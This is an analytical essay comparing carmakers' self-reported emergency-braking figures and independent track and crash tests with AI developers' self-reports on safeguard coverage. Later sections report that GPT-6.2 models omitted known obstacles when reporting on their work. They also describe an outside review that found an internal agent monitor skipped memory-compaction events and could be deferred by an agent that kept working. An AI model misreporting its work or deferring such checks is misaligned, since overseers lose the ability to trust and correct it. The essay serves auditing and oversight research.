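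Friedberg calculates that if all 654,000 people who bought a Ford F-Series truck in 2022 had chosen the cheapest F-150 and added the warning, they would have spent nearly $1 billion on the warning. This is not a good estimate of what buyers actually spent, because they did not all make those choices and the F-Series includes larger trucks that the study did not price.

The most recent proposals would end the practice by law. The National Consumers League wants Congress to make companies sell optional safety systems separately from unrelated equipment, and offer any such system on every version of a model if they offer it on one. Companies that broke the rule would face penalties of up to $50,120 per violation. The League is asking for less than Consumer Reports does, since companies could still charge extra for these systems.

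Consumer Reports now applies the every-variant rule in its ratings. Its 2026 safety verdict has three grades, and a car must have AEB with pedestrian detection on every variant to reach the middle one. The top grade also requires highway-speed AEB and blind spot warning on every variant. The Subaru Forester is one of the organisation's top picks but misses the top grade because Consumer Reports found that some variants lacked blind spot warning.

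### Incomplete figures and false ones

A self-report is false if its number is wrong by the definition the company used, and incomplete if the number is right but the report omits something the reader needs to know. Subaru's 99 percent was incomplete for people who wanted a manual gearbox. It would have been false if Subaru had built 100 eligible cars and put conforming brakes on only 90.

Consumer Reports' count was good at finding incomplete figures. Whenever a maker's production share was high and its model share low, some buyers were going without AEB or paying extra for it, and a shopper knew to look at the specification of the exact variant. The count was almost useless for finding false ones. Suppose a maker sells three models:

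- Model A is 60 percent of its production and has AEB as standard.
- Model B is 30 percent, with AEB as an option.
- Model C is 10 percent and does not offer AEB at all.

The true production share must be at least 60 percent, since every Model A has the system, and at most 90 percent, since no Model C does. An outsider with this list could disprove a reported share of 95 percent, but not a reported share of 85 percent if the true share was 65 percent. Consumer Reports' published figure for this maker would be 33 percent, without sales data, which is compatible with almost any production share.

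The one exception is a model share of 100 percent, because if every variant of every model has AEB, every car built must have it. Four makers had a model share of 100 percent for 2021 but reported lower figures for vehicles built in the 2021 production year: Toyota with 97 percent, Mazda with 96, Mitsubishi with 92 and Jaguar Land Rover with 60. This is probably because some of the cars they built after 1 September 2020 still belonged to the 2020 model year. Jaguar Land Rover had also not declared that all its systems met the pledge's requirements. All four makers reported less AEB than the count implied, whereas a company trying to look good would have reported more.

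The revised figures for 2017 are the closest thing to evidence of an error, and the largest revision was BMW's, from 58 to 28 percent. The makers' letters suggest an innocent cause. In the documents that Beuse filed, Audi promised to report the share of its vehicles that "conform to the specifications" of the pledge. BMW's letter is otherwise almost identical, but it promised the share "with an AEB system". BMW may have first counted every car with automatic brakes and later only those that met the pledge's requirements. Neither BMW nor NHTSA has confirmed this. If this explanation is right, both numbers were accurate, but the first included cars that didn't conform to the pledge, although the table's heading referred only to those that did.

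None of the releases, price studies or news reports shows that a maker's production figure was false. The only correction with a published reason is the one Consumer Reports made to its F-150 price. The lack of a proven error is only limited evidence that the figures were accurate, because nobody was responsible for looking for errors. An audit would have been possible, since makers can list the identification numbers of the cars they built with AEB, as some did for IIHS's crash research. An auditor could have drawn a few hundred numbers from each list and inspected those cars at dealerships.

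## Track tests and crash records: whether fitted systems work

An auditor who inspected every car on a maker's list could confirm that each had automatic emergency braking (AEB), but not whether it could prevent a crash. To find that out, insurers, a motoring organisation and the government have driven cars at dummy targets on test tracks. Some car makers have also shared their build records so researchers can look for the effect of AEB in police crash reports.

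### The test that every car passed

IIHS's original test sent a car at a stationary dummy vehicle at 12 and 25 mph. At first the test separated good systems from weak ones, such as the 2013 Audi A4's. By the end of 2022, every vehicle IIHS tested was earning the top rating, "superior", so the institute dropped the test. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, IIHS wrote the requirements when the technology was fairly new, and they covered only low-speed crashes.

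A test that every car passes confirms a minimum standard, but it doesn't help buyers choose between cars and gives makers no reason to improve. Top ratings for every car may also make buyers too confident about faster crashes, which the test didn't cover. IIHS published the first results of a harder test in April 2024. Of ten small SUVs, only the Subaru Forester earned a "good" rating. The Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4 were "acceptable", three others were "marginal", and the Chevrolet Equinox, Mazda CX-5, Mitsubishi Outlander and Volkswagen Taos were "poor".

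The new IIHS test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. Cars approach a dummy car and a dummy motorcycle, each either in the middle of the lane or off to one side. They also approach a semitrailer, but the driver steers away at the end and only the warning counts. Two-thirds of the points are for slowing down and one-third for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. If a car hardly slows in the slower runs, IIHS scores only its warnings in the faster ones.

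By February 2025 the results looked much better. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable. Those rated good stopped short of the dummy car in every trial. Those rated acceptable all hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph test, some while still going more than 25 mph. Those rated poor hit a motorcycle in the middle of the lane even in the 31 mph test, although they usually warned the driver in time about cars and trailers.

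The jump from 3 in 10 to 22 in 30 probably overstates the improvement, because the first group contained only small SUVs, while the second included BMWs, a Cadillac and the Forester, which had already done well. The Mazda CX-5 is better evidence. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the 2025 model was rated poor and the redesigned 2026 model good. The share of models rated good or acceptable also rose in larger samples, from more than 70 percent of 85 vehicles from the 2025 model year to more than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested by March 2026, according to IIHS (2026). These are shares of the models IIHS tested, so they do not show what proportion of cars sold can stop at these speeds.

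From 2026, a car can win an IIHS safety award only if the qualifying system is standard, so the awards depend on both how well a system works and whether every buyer gets it. The 2020 Silverado would not qualify because its top-rated automatic braking was optional. IIHS still rates optional systems separately. The Mercedes-Benz E-Class, for example, is rated good with an optional system and acceptable with the standard one.

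### Faster roads and intersections

AAA, a federation of motoring clubs, designed its trials around the crashes that hurt people. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* analysed crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020. Rear-end crashes caused 36 percent of the injuries but only 8 percent of the deaths, and 72 percent of those deaths happened on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. Crashes in which a car hit the side of another at a right angle, or turned across the path of an oncoming one, together caused 43 percent of the injuries and 39 percent of the deaths. Both kinds are common at intersections.

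In 2022 AAA tested four popular models with AEB as standard: the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4. At 30 mph they avoided a stationary dummy car in 17 of 20 runs. At 40 mph they avoided it in 6 of 20. In the other 14, AEB cut their speed by an average of 62 percent, to about 15 mph at impact. Every run in the two intersection tests ended in a collision, and AEB did not make any of the collisions less severe.

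These cars were consistent with the makers' pledge, which covered only crashes into a vehicle ahead. But a buyer who hears that a car brakes automatically in an emergency could easily expect it to react to another car crossing its path.

AAA objected to "exclusively designing test standards around known system capabilities". Starting with easy tests can make sense, because buyers can't compare cars if every car fails. IIHS's low-speed runs were useful while some cars were still failing them. AAA's objection is stronger for the later years, when nearly every car passed and most serious rear-end crashes happened at speeds above those tested.

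NHTSA has since written a much harder test for its ratings programme. Under its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), a car must pass 36 runs. In 34 of them, it approaches a vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. The car travels at up to 50 mph when it must brake by itself, and at up to 62 mph when a robot also presses the brake pedal. The other two runs check that the car does not brake hard when there is no danger. The car gets one attempt at each run and fails the whole assessment if it touches the target even once.

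In November 2026 NHTSA announced that its preliminary tests of 2025 models suggested that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement contained no counts or model names, and NHTSA used the results to justify delaying the federal standard, so they are weak evidence of how often the systems fail.

The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Eight months earlier, IIHS had described "fast progress". Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. A car that slows from 43 mph to 5 mph before it hits the target earns points from IIHS for losing most of its speed, but it fails NHTSA's new test. IIHS's top test speed is also almost 20 mph lower than NHTSA's.

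### Who runs the government's tests

The evidence behind a check mark for a car's AEB on NHTSA's website usually comes from the maker, though the mark might suggest that the government tested the car. In *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)*, its decision to include AEB in its ratings programme, NHTSA agreed to recommend only systems that met its performance criteria. Each year it asks makers which of their vehicles meet them. In its *Request Letter*, the agency promises to recommend any vehicle that meets the criteria according to the "supporting data" that the maker enters in a spreadsheet.

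NHTSA then checks a sample. For the 2021 model year, it picked 19 vehicles, including the Toyota Camry, the Ram 1500 and the Chevrolet Tahoe, for verification tests of their driver-assistance systems. These tests can expose a maker that declares a pass its car did not achieve, but only if NHTSA picks that model.

According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the share of vehicles meeting the programme's criteria for automatic braking rose from under 5 percent when the programme first included it to over 80 percent for 2023 models. Most of that rise is based on makers' declarations. These figures are still better evidence than the pledge's, because the criteria are stricter and NHTSA tests some of the cars itself.

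The harder test will also depend on makers' declarations. NHTSA had planned to introduce it for 2026 models but postponed it until 2027, partly because the makers' trade association asked for more time to redesign and test cars. The agency is using the delay to try the new procedures on 2025 models and correct any faults in the procedures. Makers whose 2026 models already pass can claim credit early. Makers can carry a declaration over to the next model year only if no change to the car's hardware or software would affect its performance in the test.

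### When the car changes after the test

Tesla's record shows why such a condition is needed. The company changes its cars during production runs and sends software updates to cars it has already sold. NHTSA noted in its first release of the manufacturers' figures that AEB was inactive on some Teslas for part of 2017.

Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* probably describes the same episode. Tesla sold some Model X cars without active AEB in 2016 and took six months to fix this with a software update. In 2018, some owners lost AEB for more than a day after another update.

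The second case began in spring 2021, when Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y and relied on cameras alone. Nobody outside the company had tested the new braking system when the cars went on sale. Tesla warned on its website that the cars might arrive with some features "temporarily limited or inactive", but did not list them all. After Tesla briefed NHTSA on the change, the agency updated its website to show that AEB and collision warning were not available on Model 3s built on or after 27 April. Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" label from the Model 3, and IIHS withdrew its highest award.

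IIHS soon tested a Model 3 with the camera system, and it performed about as well as the radar version. The camera version earned "superior" for avoiding other vehicles and "advanced", one grade lower, for avoiding pedestrians. Both organisations restored their awards to the Model 3. The Model Y, a similar car with the same cameras, remained without them because IIHS had not yet tested it.

On the day the awards returned, NHTSA's website still listed AEB as unavailable on the new Model 3. The agency told Consumer Reports that it lists a feature only after verifying it or after the maker reports that it meets the criteria. "Not available" could mean only that nobody had confirmed the system's performance, much like Jaguar Land Rover's zeros in the pledge's tables. It is still unclear whether Tesla delivered any cars without working AEB that spring. Consumer Reports asked, but the company did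 not answer.

The retest suggests that the change did no harm, but for several weeks the published ratings applied to a car that Tesla no longer built. The same problem arises when an AI developer releases a different version of a model from the one outsiders tested.

### Linking build records to crashes

Track tests use a few cars in conditions the tester chooses. Crash records cover ordinary roads, but carmakers hold the information on which cars had AEB, and IIHS had to infer much of it from trim levels in its earlier crash study.

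The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which car makers and NHTSA set up in 2018, obtains the information directly. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, operates the partnership and holds the data. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* traces the idea to a similar aviation scheme in which airlines and their regulator have shared safety data since 2007.

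Nine carmakers gave MITRE records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, listing the driver-assistance features each vehicle had when it left the factory. MITRE also received reports of 21.2 million crashes from 16 states. It matched the two sets by vehicle identification number and found 7.7 million of the 98 million vehicles in the crash reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (January 2025) announced the first results from this dataset.

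PARTS compares two kinds of crash rather than simply counting crashes, because cars with AEB might be driven more or less than cars without it, and nobody recorded the mileage. AEB should reduce how often a car runs into the vehicle in front, but should make little difference to how often other drivers hit it from behind. The number of times other drivers hit a group of cars from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much time those cars spend in traffic.

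Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times, and other drivers hit them from behind 1,000 times. Cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front 500 times, and other drivers hit them from behind 1,000 times. The estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front is then 1 − (500/1,000) ÷ (1,000/1,000), or 50 percent. PARTS also adjusts for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

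The method would overstate the benefit if cars that brake suddenly are more likely to be hit from behind. If the AEB cars were hit from behind 1,100 times instead of 1,000, the same calculation would give about 55 percent. PARTS cites evaluations based on vehicles' actual mileage that support its choice of comparison.

So few new cars lack AEB that its effect is hard to separate from the other advantages of a newer car. PARTS therefore estimated the effect of newness and subtracted it from the results for model years 2020 onwards.

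### What the crash records show

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) extended the work to injuries. The table gives its main estimates for AEB and for pedestrian AEB, which also detects pedestrians and cyclists. The last column is the 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for faults in the data or the method.

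| Feature and crashes counted | Reduction (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AEB: all crashes into the vehicle ahead | 49.1 | 48.5 to 49.7 |
| AEB: those with a moderate or worse injury | 55.3 | 53.8 to 56.8 |
| AEB: those with a serious or fatal injury | 41.8 | 36.2 to 46.9 |
| Pedestrian AEB: crashes with any injury | 8.5 | 3.6 to 13.2 |
| Pedestrian AEB: those with a serious or fatal injury | 10.0 | 1.5 to 17.8 |

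AEB roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead, close to what IIHS found in its research on older cars. The effect is smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle, and this fits AAA's figures on where people die. There were too few deaths for PARTS to estimate the effect on them reliably, so it plans to use a national database of fatal crashes instead.

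The systems also seem to be improving. The reduction in all crashes was 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. AEB made less difference in bad weather, in full-size pickups and for older drivers.

The results for pedestrian AEB show that fitting a system widely does not guarantee much protection. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) found pedestrian AEB on almost as many new vehicles as ordinary AEB, but the reduction in crashes was less than a fifth as large. The table gives the share of the nine makers' vehicles with each kind of braking. The 2023 figures cover only vehicles built by the end of July.

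| Model year | AEB (%) | Pedestrian AEB (%) | Intersection AEB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 2017 | 25.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| 2019 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 13.3 |
| 2023 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 34.2 |

The share of vehicles with AEB rose from 4 to 94 percent in eight model years. Intersection AEB, which brakes for the kinds of crash that none of AAA's four cars avoided, was still on only about a third of vehicles in 2023.

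These fitment figures are lower than the pledge's in the early years. For 2017, PARTS gives 25 percent, while the twenty makers in the pledge reported about 30 percent. The PARTS figure omits several makers that fitted AEB early, such as Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, and includes some heavy pickups that had a later deadline, both of which should lower it. But it also counts systems whether or not they meet a performance standard, which should raise it. The two sets of figures are broadly compatible, but both come from the makers, so neither independently confirms the other.

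### How far the makers' records can be trusted

The crash results provide a partial check on the equipment records. Suppose AEB prevents half of these crashes, but one in ten of the cars that makers listed as having it lacked it. Those cars would crash at the old rate, and the measured reduction would fall from 50 percent to 45. A maker that overstated how many of its cars had AEB would therefore make the system look less effective. A reduction of 49 percent is hard to reconcile with widespread false reporting by the nine makers, but errors of a few percent, or larger ones at a single small company, could easily go unnoticed.

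The PARTS estimate also includes any cars whose drivers had turned AEB off, because the records show what each car had when it was built but not whether AEB was on at the time of a crash. The estimate therefore probably understates the effect of an active system.

The police reports leave out crashes that nobody reported, and officers rather than doctors judged how badly people were hurt. PARTS also cannot tell whether AEB prevented an injury crash or made it mild enough that nobody was hurt.

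The public also cannot see which makers' brakes work best. PARTS publishes only combined results, and it included a class of vehicle only if at least three makers had models in it, so that nobody could identify a company's figures. Each maker can privately compare its own cars with the average. A shopper who wants to compare a Ford with a Toyota has to rely on the track tests.

Makers probably would not have handed over these records without that protection. The Department of Transportation pays all the partnership's costs but cannot make a company join or stay. NHTSA has one vote, the same as each maker, and all the partners must agree on every decision. A single company could therefore, in principle, block a study it expected to dislike, although there is no public evidence that any has done so.

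Eleven carmakers now belong to PARTS. All but Kia and Nissan supplied data for the injury study, and those nine account for about 80 percent of the market. Tesla is not a member, so the study can't show whether Tesla's switch from radar to cameras affected how often its cars crash.

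## What AI developers report, and which versions it covers

Car makers reported their progress on automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a single percentage each year, with a published definition. AI developers report on their safeguards in system cards, which are mostly prose and test scores. Both are self-reports, but readers have to work out more from a system card, including which models and products each safeguard covers and how much use it leaves uncovered.

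### Keeping track of versions

Developers change their models so often that it is hard to keep track of versions. OpenAI published at least eight system cards, updates and addenda between late June and mid-November 2026.

| Date (2026) | What the document covered |
|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, for a small group of trusted partners |
| 9 July | The same three models, at their wider launch |
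| August | New versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a set of always-on agents added later that month |
| 7 October | Updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for the life sciences |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

A car usually keeps the same equipment for a whole model year. GPT-6 Sol and Luna first appeared in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported on new versions of both 15 days later. GPT-6.1 Terra has no separate card, so its test results are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

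In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent, so each name referred to two models. In its card, the company distinguished them by month of release and said it had given the August versions the safeguards described in the earlier GPT-5.6 card. An outsider who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month still had to know which product it came from, because a result for the August version might not hold for the July version in Codex.

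OpenAI also edits its cards after publication. The change log for the Astra card lists six changes in September, including corrections to scores on a health test that the company had run with the wrong configuration. NHTSA did not explain its revisions to the car makers' figures for 2017.

### Flagship and smaller models

A developer may apply more safeguards to its flagship model than to its cheaper ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models and describes "a tailored set of safeguards, adapted to each model's capability profile". Readers can't assume that Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, has all of Sol's safeguards.

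OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and ties safeguards to them. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research.

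A gap in coverage between models can be reasonable. AEB is useful on every car because any car can run into the one ahead, but a small model that lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a weapon may not need a filter for weapons requests. If an outsider counted models the way Consumer Reports counted cars, a developer would score lower for leaving the filter off a model that could do no harm without it.

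In its broadest statement about coverage, OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring looks for signs that a model is acting against its makers' intentions. The statement leaves out conversations in which Astra only writes text, and it does not mention Sol or Luna. OpenAI may monitor those as well, but readers can't infer that from the statement. Tool use is a sensible place to begin, because a model with tools can delete files or send messages without needing a person to act on what it writes.

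### The same model in different products

OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that screen for misuse, and later checks its records for abuse. Training changes the model itself, so it affects the model's behavior wherever the model is used. The classifiers and later checks are separate systems on the company's servers, so OpenAI could use them for one product and not another.

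Many of the scores in a card describe the model without these outer layers. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get around a model's refusals, on Astra without its production safeguards. This is a fair way to measure the training, but it probably makes Astra look easier to misuse than it is in practice. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, so scores in the same card can apply to different configurations.

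OpenAI reported a fix for GPT-6.2 in one product, Codex. It found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. But OpenAI also offers the models in ChatGPT Work and through its programming interface (API), which other companies use to build their own products. A company that builds a coding agent on the API writes its own instructions, and would have to add similar ones to get the same benefit. OpenAI's statement can therefore be true of Codex but incomplete for that company.

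The difference resembles the one between a truck's trim levels. A truck buyer in 2020 could find automatic emergency braking on the list of options, but an API customer may not know there is anything to ask for.

### Restricted access, downloads and internal use

The least restricted version of an AI model may be the one for the most trusted customers, whereas the car variant most likely to lack AEB was the cheapest. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI initially limited Astra to defensive security work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak were to get more advanced uses later.

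For these users, the developer relies more on checking who they are and less on blocking what they ask. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-science model. An outsider who counted only filters could wrongly conclude that such a model was unprotected. Developers can also vet users before a general launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave the models to a few trusted partners at the US government's request.

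Safeguards can differ between users of the same product. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document it uses in training to set out how the model should behave and why. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and the company said that some models it had trained for specialised uses did not fully fit it. Anthropic therefore did not claim that the constitution describes every model it runs.

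Downloadable models are harder to include in any coverage figure. Google and OpenAI have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some models, including Gemma and gpt-oss, so anyone can run them on their own computers. The developer's server filters and monitoring do not come with the download, and users can retrain the model to weaken its refusals. The developer has no record of how much people use these copies, so it can report coverage for the services it runs but can't calculate a percentage for all use of the model.

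Outsiders also cannot examine models that a developer uses only internally, since no customer can try them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them. According to the Astra card, the company monitored all internal tool use by Astra models with a system that alerts people who can stop the work, and it paused any work that did not yet comply. It later based its external monitoring on this system, so in this case monitoring covered OpenAI's own staff before its customers.

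### What 98 percent can mean

The table uses an invented developer with four products and a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. This example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The tokens in the table are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that developers count to measure how much a model reads and writes.

| Product | Requests a day | Tokens per request | Filter |
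|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 900,000 | 1,000 | On |
| Coding tool | 80,000 | 20,000 | On |
| API | 15,000 | 100,000 | Off |
| Programme for virus researchers | 5,000 | 100,000 | Off |

The developer can truthfully report that the filter covers 98 percent of requests (980,000 of a million) or 50 percent of products (two of four). The filter covers only about 56 percent of tokens (2.5 billion of 4.5 billion), because API customers and researchers send much longer requests. It covers no requests in the researchers' programme, where the model answers detailed questions about dangerous viruses that it would refuse elsewhere.

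The share of requests shows how likely an ordinary request is to pass through the filter. A company choosing between the coding tool and the API needs the figure for each product. The share of tokens better shows how much of the model's work the filter screens, which matters when an agent spends hours on a single request. A biosecurity official would care most about the zero for researchers, and then about how the developer vets them.

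The braking pledge's combined total could hide the heavy pickups in the same way, but the problem is worse for AI because people who want to misuse a model can choose which product to use. Drivers don't pick a car without AEB to hit somebody, so a maker that fits AEB to 98 percent of its cars has probably dealt with most of the crashes that AEB could prevent. Someone who wants help with a weapon will move to the API after the chat app refuses. If signing up for the API is easy, the 2 percent of requests without a filter could include most of the dangerous ones. In that case, the product count is the more useful warning, even though it exaggerates the gap for an ordinary user.

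The comparison with cars works better for accidental harm. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake does not choose a product because it lacks monitoring, so the share of the agent's work that the developer monitors is a reasonable guide to the share of such accidents the developer could catch.

### A published percentage and an outside estimate

At least one developer has published a coverage percentage. OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1 percent of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The monitor is an AI model that reviews what OpenAI's internal agents do and passes suspicious cases to people. The figure does not cover customers' use.

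Outsiders later made their own estimate of how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. Outside estimates are very unusual for a safeguard inside a company. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, two non-profits that work on AI safety, examined the monitoring for three weeks in July and August, with this estimate as one of their main aims (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

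The table gives the figures reported by Bot Mutiny and by Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*. Their figures depended on which agents they counted.

| Internal activity | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| Agents using OpenAI's strongest models through one of its main interfaces | 75 to 94% of traffic eligible |
| Codex agents within that group | 99.2% of traffic eligible |
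| Eligible Codex traffic, May to July | About 10% probably missed |
| Training runs using reinforcement learning | Not covered when the review began |
| Agents on a separate service for researchers | Left out, because METR could not measure its size |

"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Some of it might not have arrived because of errors, overload or bugs. For example, the monitor skipped compaction events, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. METR estimated that this fault left about a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored. If 99.2 percent of Codex traffic was eligible, that estimate implies that the monitor covered roughly 89 percent of all Codex traffic.

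This does not show that OpenAI's March figure was false. The 10 percent estimate covers May to July, and the pages that report it do not give a figure for March. OpenAI may also have counted traffic as covered if it was supposed to reach the monitor. By that definition, its figure of more than 99.9 percent is close to METR's 99.2 percent, and the small difference could come from the dates or the agents each counted. But without an explanation of "coverage", the March figure was at least incomplete, and anyone who took it to mean that a monitor had read 99.9 percent of what the agents did may have been misled.

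The missing tenth was probably not a random sample either. An agent needs to compact its memory only after doing a lot of work, so the gap would have been mainly in long tasks, where a monitor is most needed if nobody is supervising. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could have put off the check indefinitely by continuing to work. METR could not check whether any agent had done so.

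Some of the findings were reassuring. The information METR saw suggested that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2 percent of requests. OpenAI's staff had found the compaction problem before METR arrived, and they fixed it during the review. OpenAI also told METR that it had monitored some training runs between March and June, but METR did not observe this.

METR published the estimates on 22 October, but they describe the system as it was on 21 July or earlier, while OpenAI was expanding it. METR said that the estimates did not establish the expanded system's coverage. In September, OpenAI claimed universal monitoring for Astra. Comparing that claim with the estimates would repeat the mistake of comparing one year's car production with the next year's models.

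OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate system. It starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and people respond at the end. A future coverage figure would need to specify which layer it covers. If a probe scans everything but an AI reviewer reads only part of it, "100 percent monitored" could be true of the probe but not of the AI review.

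### A specification sheet and a server

Anyone who doubts a car's specification sheet can go to a dealership and check the car. Outsiders can't inspect a filter on an AI developer's server this way, and the developer can change it overnight, for all customers or only some, without anyone outside noticing. Tesla's software updates created a similar problem for car testers, but a milder one because the cars were in their owners' hands.

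Car makers' build records do not show whether drivers leave AEB on, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers could record whether the filter ran on each request, because every request passes through its systems. It could then calculate exact coverage by product, model, customer type or day.

It can do this only if it keeps the right logs. OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure the compaction gap, so even people with access to the company's code had to estimate it. METR's range for the strongest models, 75 to 94 percent, could be too high or too low.

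### What an outsider can learn by asking

Someone without inside access can send requests and study the replies. Sending the same forbidden request to the chat app and to the API may show a difference between them. A polite refusal suggests that the model was trained to refuse, while an error message or an answer that breaks off halfway suggests that a separate classifier intervened. These signs are not conclusive, because a developer can make a classifier's response look like an ordinary refusal.

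Some gaps are easy to find this way. Suppose a fault leaves a filter off for a random 2 percent of requests, and the model would answer forbidden requests without it. A tester who sends 100 forbidden requests has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^100). But if the unfiltered requests all come from a group of business customers, the tester could send a million requests from an ordinary account and never find the gap.

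Safeguards that act after the model replies are even harder to detect. If a monitor only flags a conversation for someone to read later, the tester sees the same reply whether the monitor is on or off. Testing can also change which safeguards apply to the tester. OpenAI treats accounts more strictly when it considers them higher risk, and hundreds of requests about weapons are an obvious reason to do so. The tester may eventually be measuring safeguards that most users never encounter.

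A forbidden request that succeeds proves that the safeguards failed or were absent for that account and product at that moment. It is therefore much better evidence than a blocked request, which proves only that something stopped it.

### Proving what a server is running

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which software a computer has loaded. As the computer starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The processor signs the fingerprint with its built-in secret key. An outsider can then compare the fingerprint with that of a version an auditor has already examined. If the developer had removed the filter, the two fingerprints would not match.

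Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and a customer's device sends data to a server only after checking proof that the server is running a published version. Apple uses the method to protect users' privacy, but a developer could also use it to show that a filter was part of the software that handled a request.

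The method could let outsiders check some claims about coverage. If the server attached a signed receipt to each answer, showing that the filter had run, customers could check their own receipts, and an auditor could compare the total number of receipts with the total number of requests. Without a reliable total, attestation proves less, because a developer could show an auditor 9,000 servers with the filter and send some customers' requests to another 1,000 without it.

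The fingerprint also has to cover the right files. A list of exempt customers, or the setting for how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it, may be in a separate file that the server loads later. If the fingerprint leaves that file out, the developer can in effect switch the filter off without changing the fingerprint. If it includes the file, every small adjustment produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to review, which would be a lot of work for a company that updates its models every few weeks. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the filter is present, so it can't confirm that the filter catches anything.

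The hardware also has a weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the signing keys from servers with Intel processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the proof. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would stop most criminals but not the company that owns the server, whose claims the attestation is supposed to check.

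## Outside scorers who read what developers publish

Several groups score AI developers by reading their system cards, policies and reports, much as Consumer Reports counted car models from published specifications. The AI scorers work independently, but most of their evidence is self-reported by the developers, and they can rarely check it the way someone could check a car's specifications by looking at the car at a dealership.

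### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models can and cannot do. The car makers' letters had set a 95 percent target and a yearly figure, but the White House's three-page document had neither.

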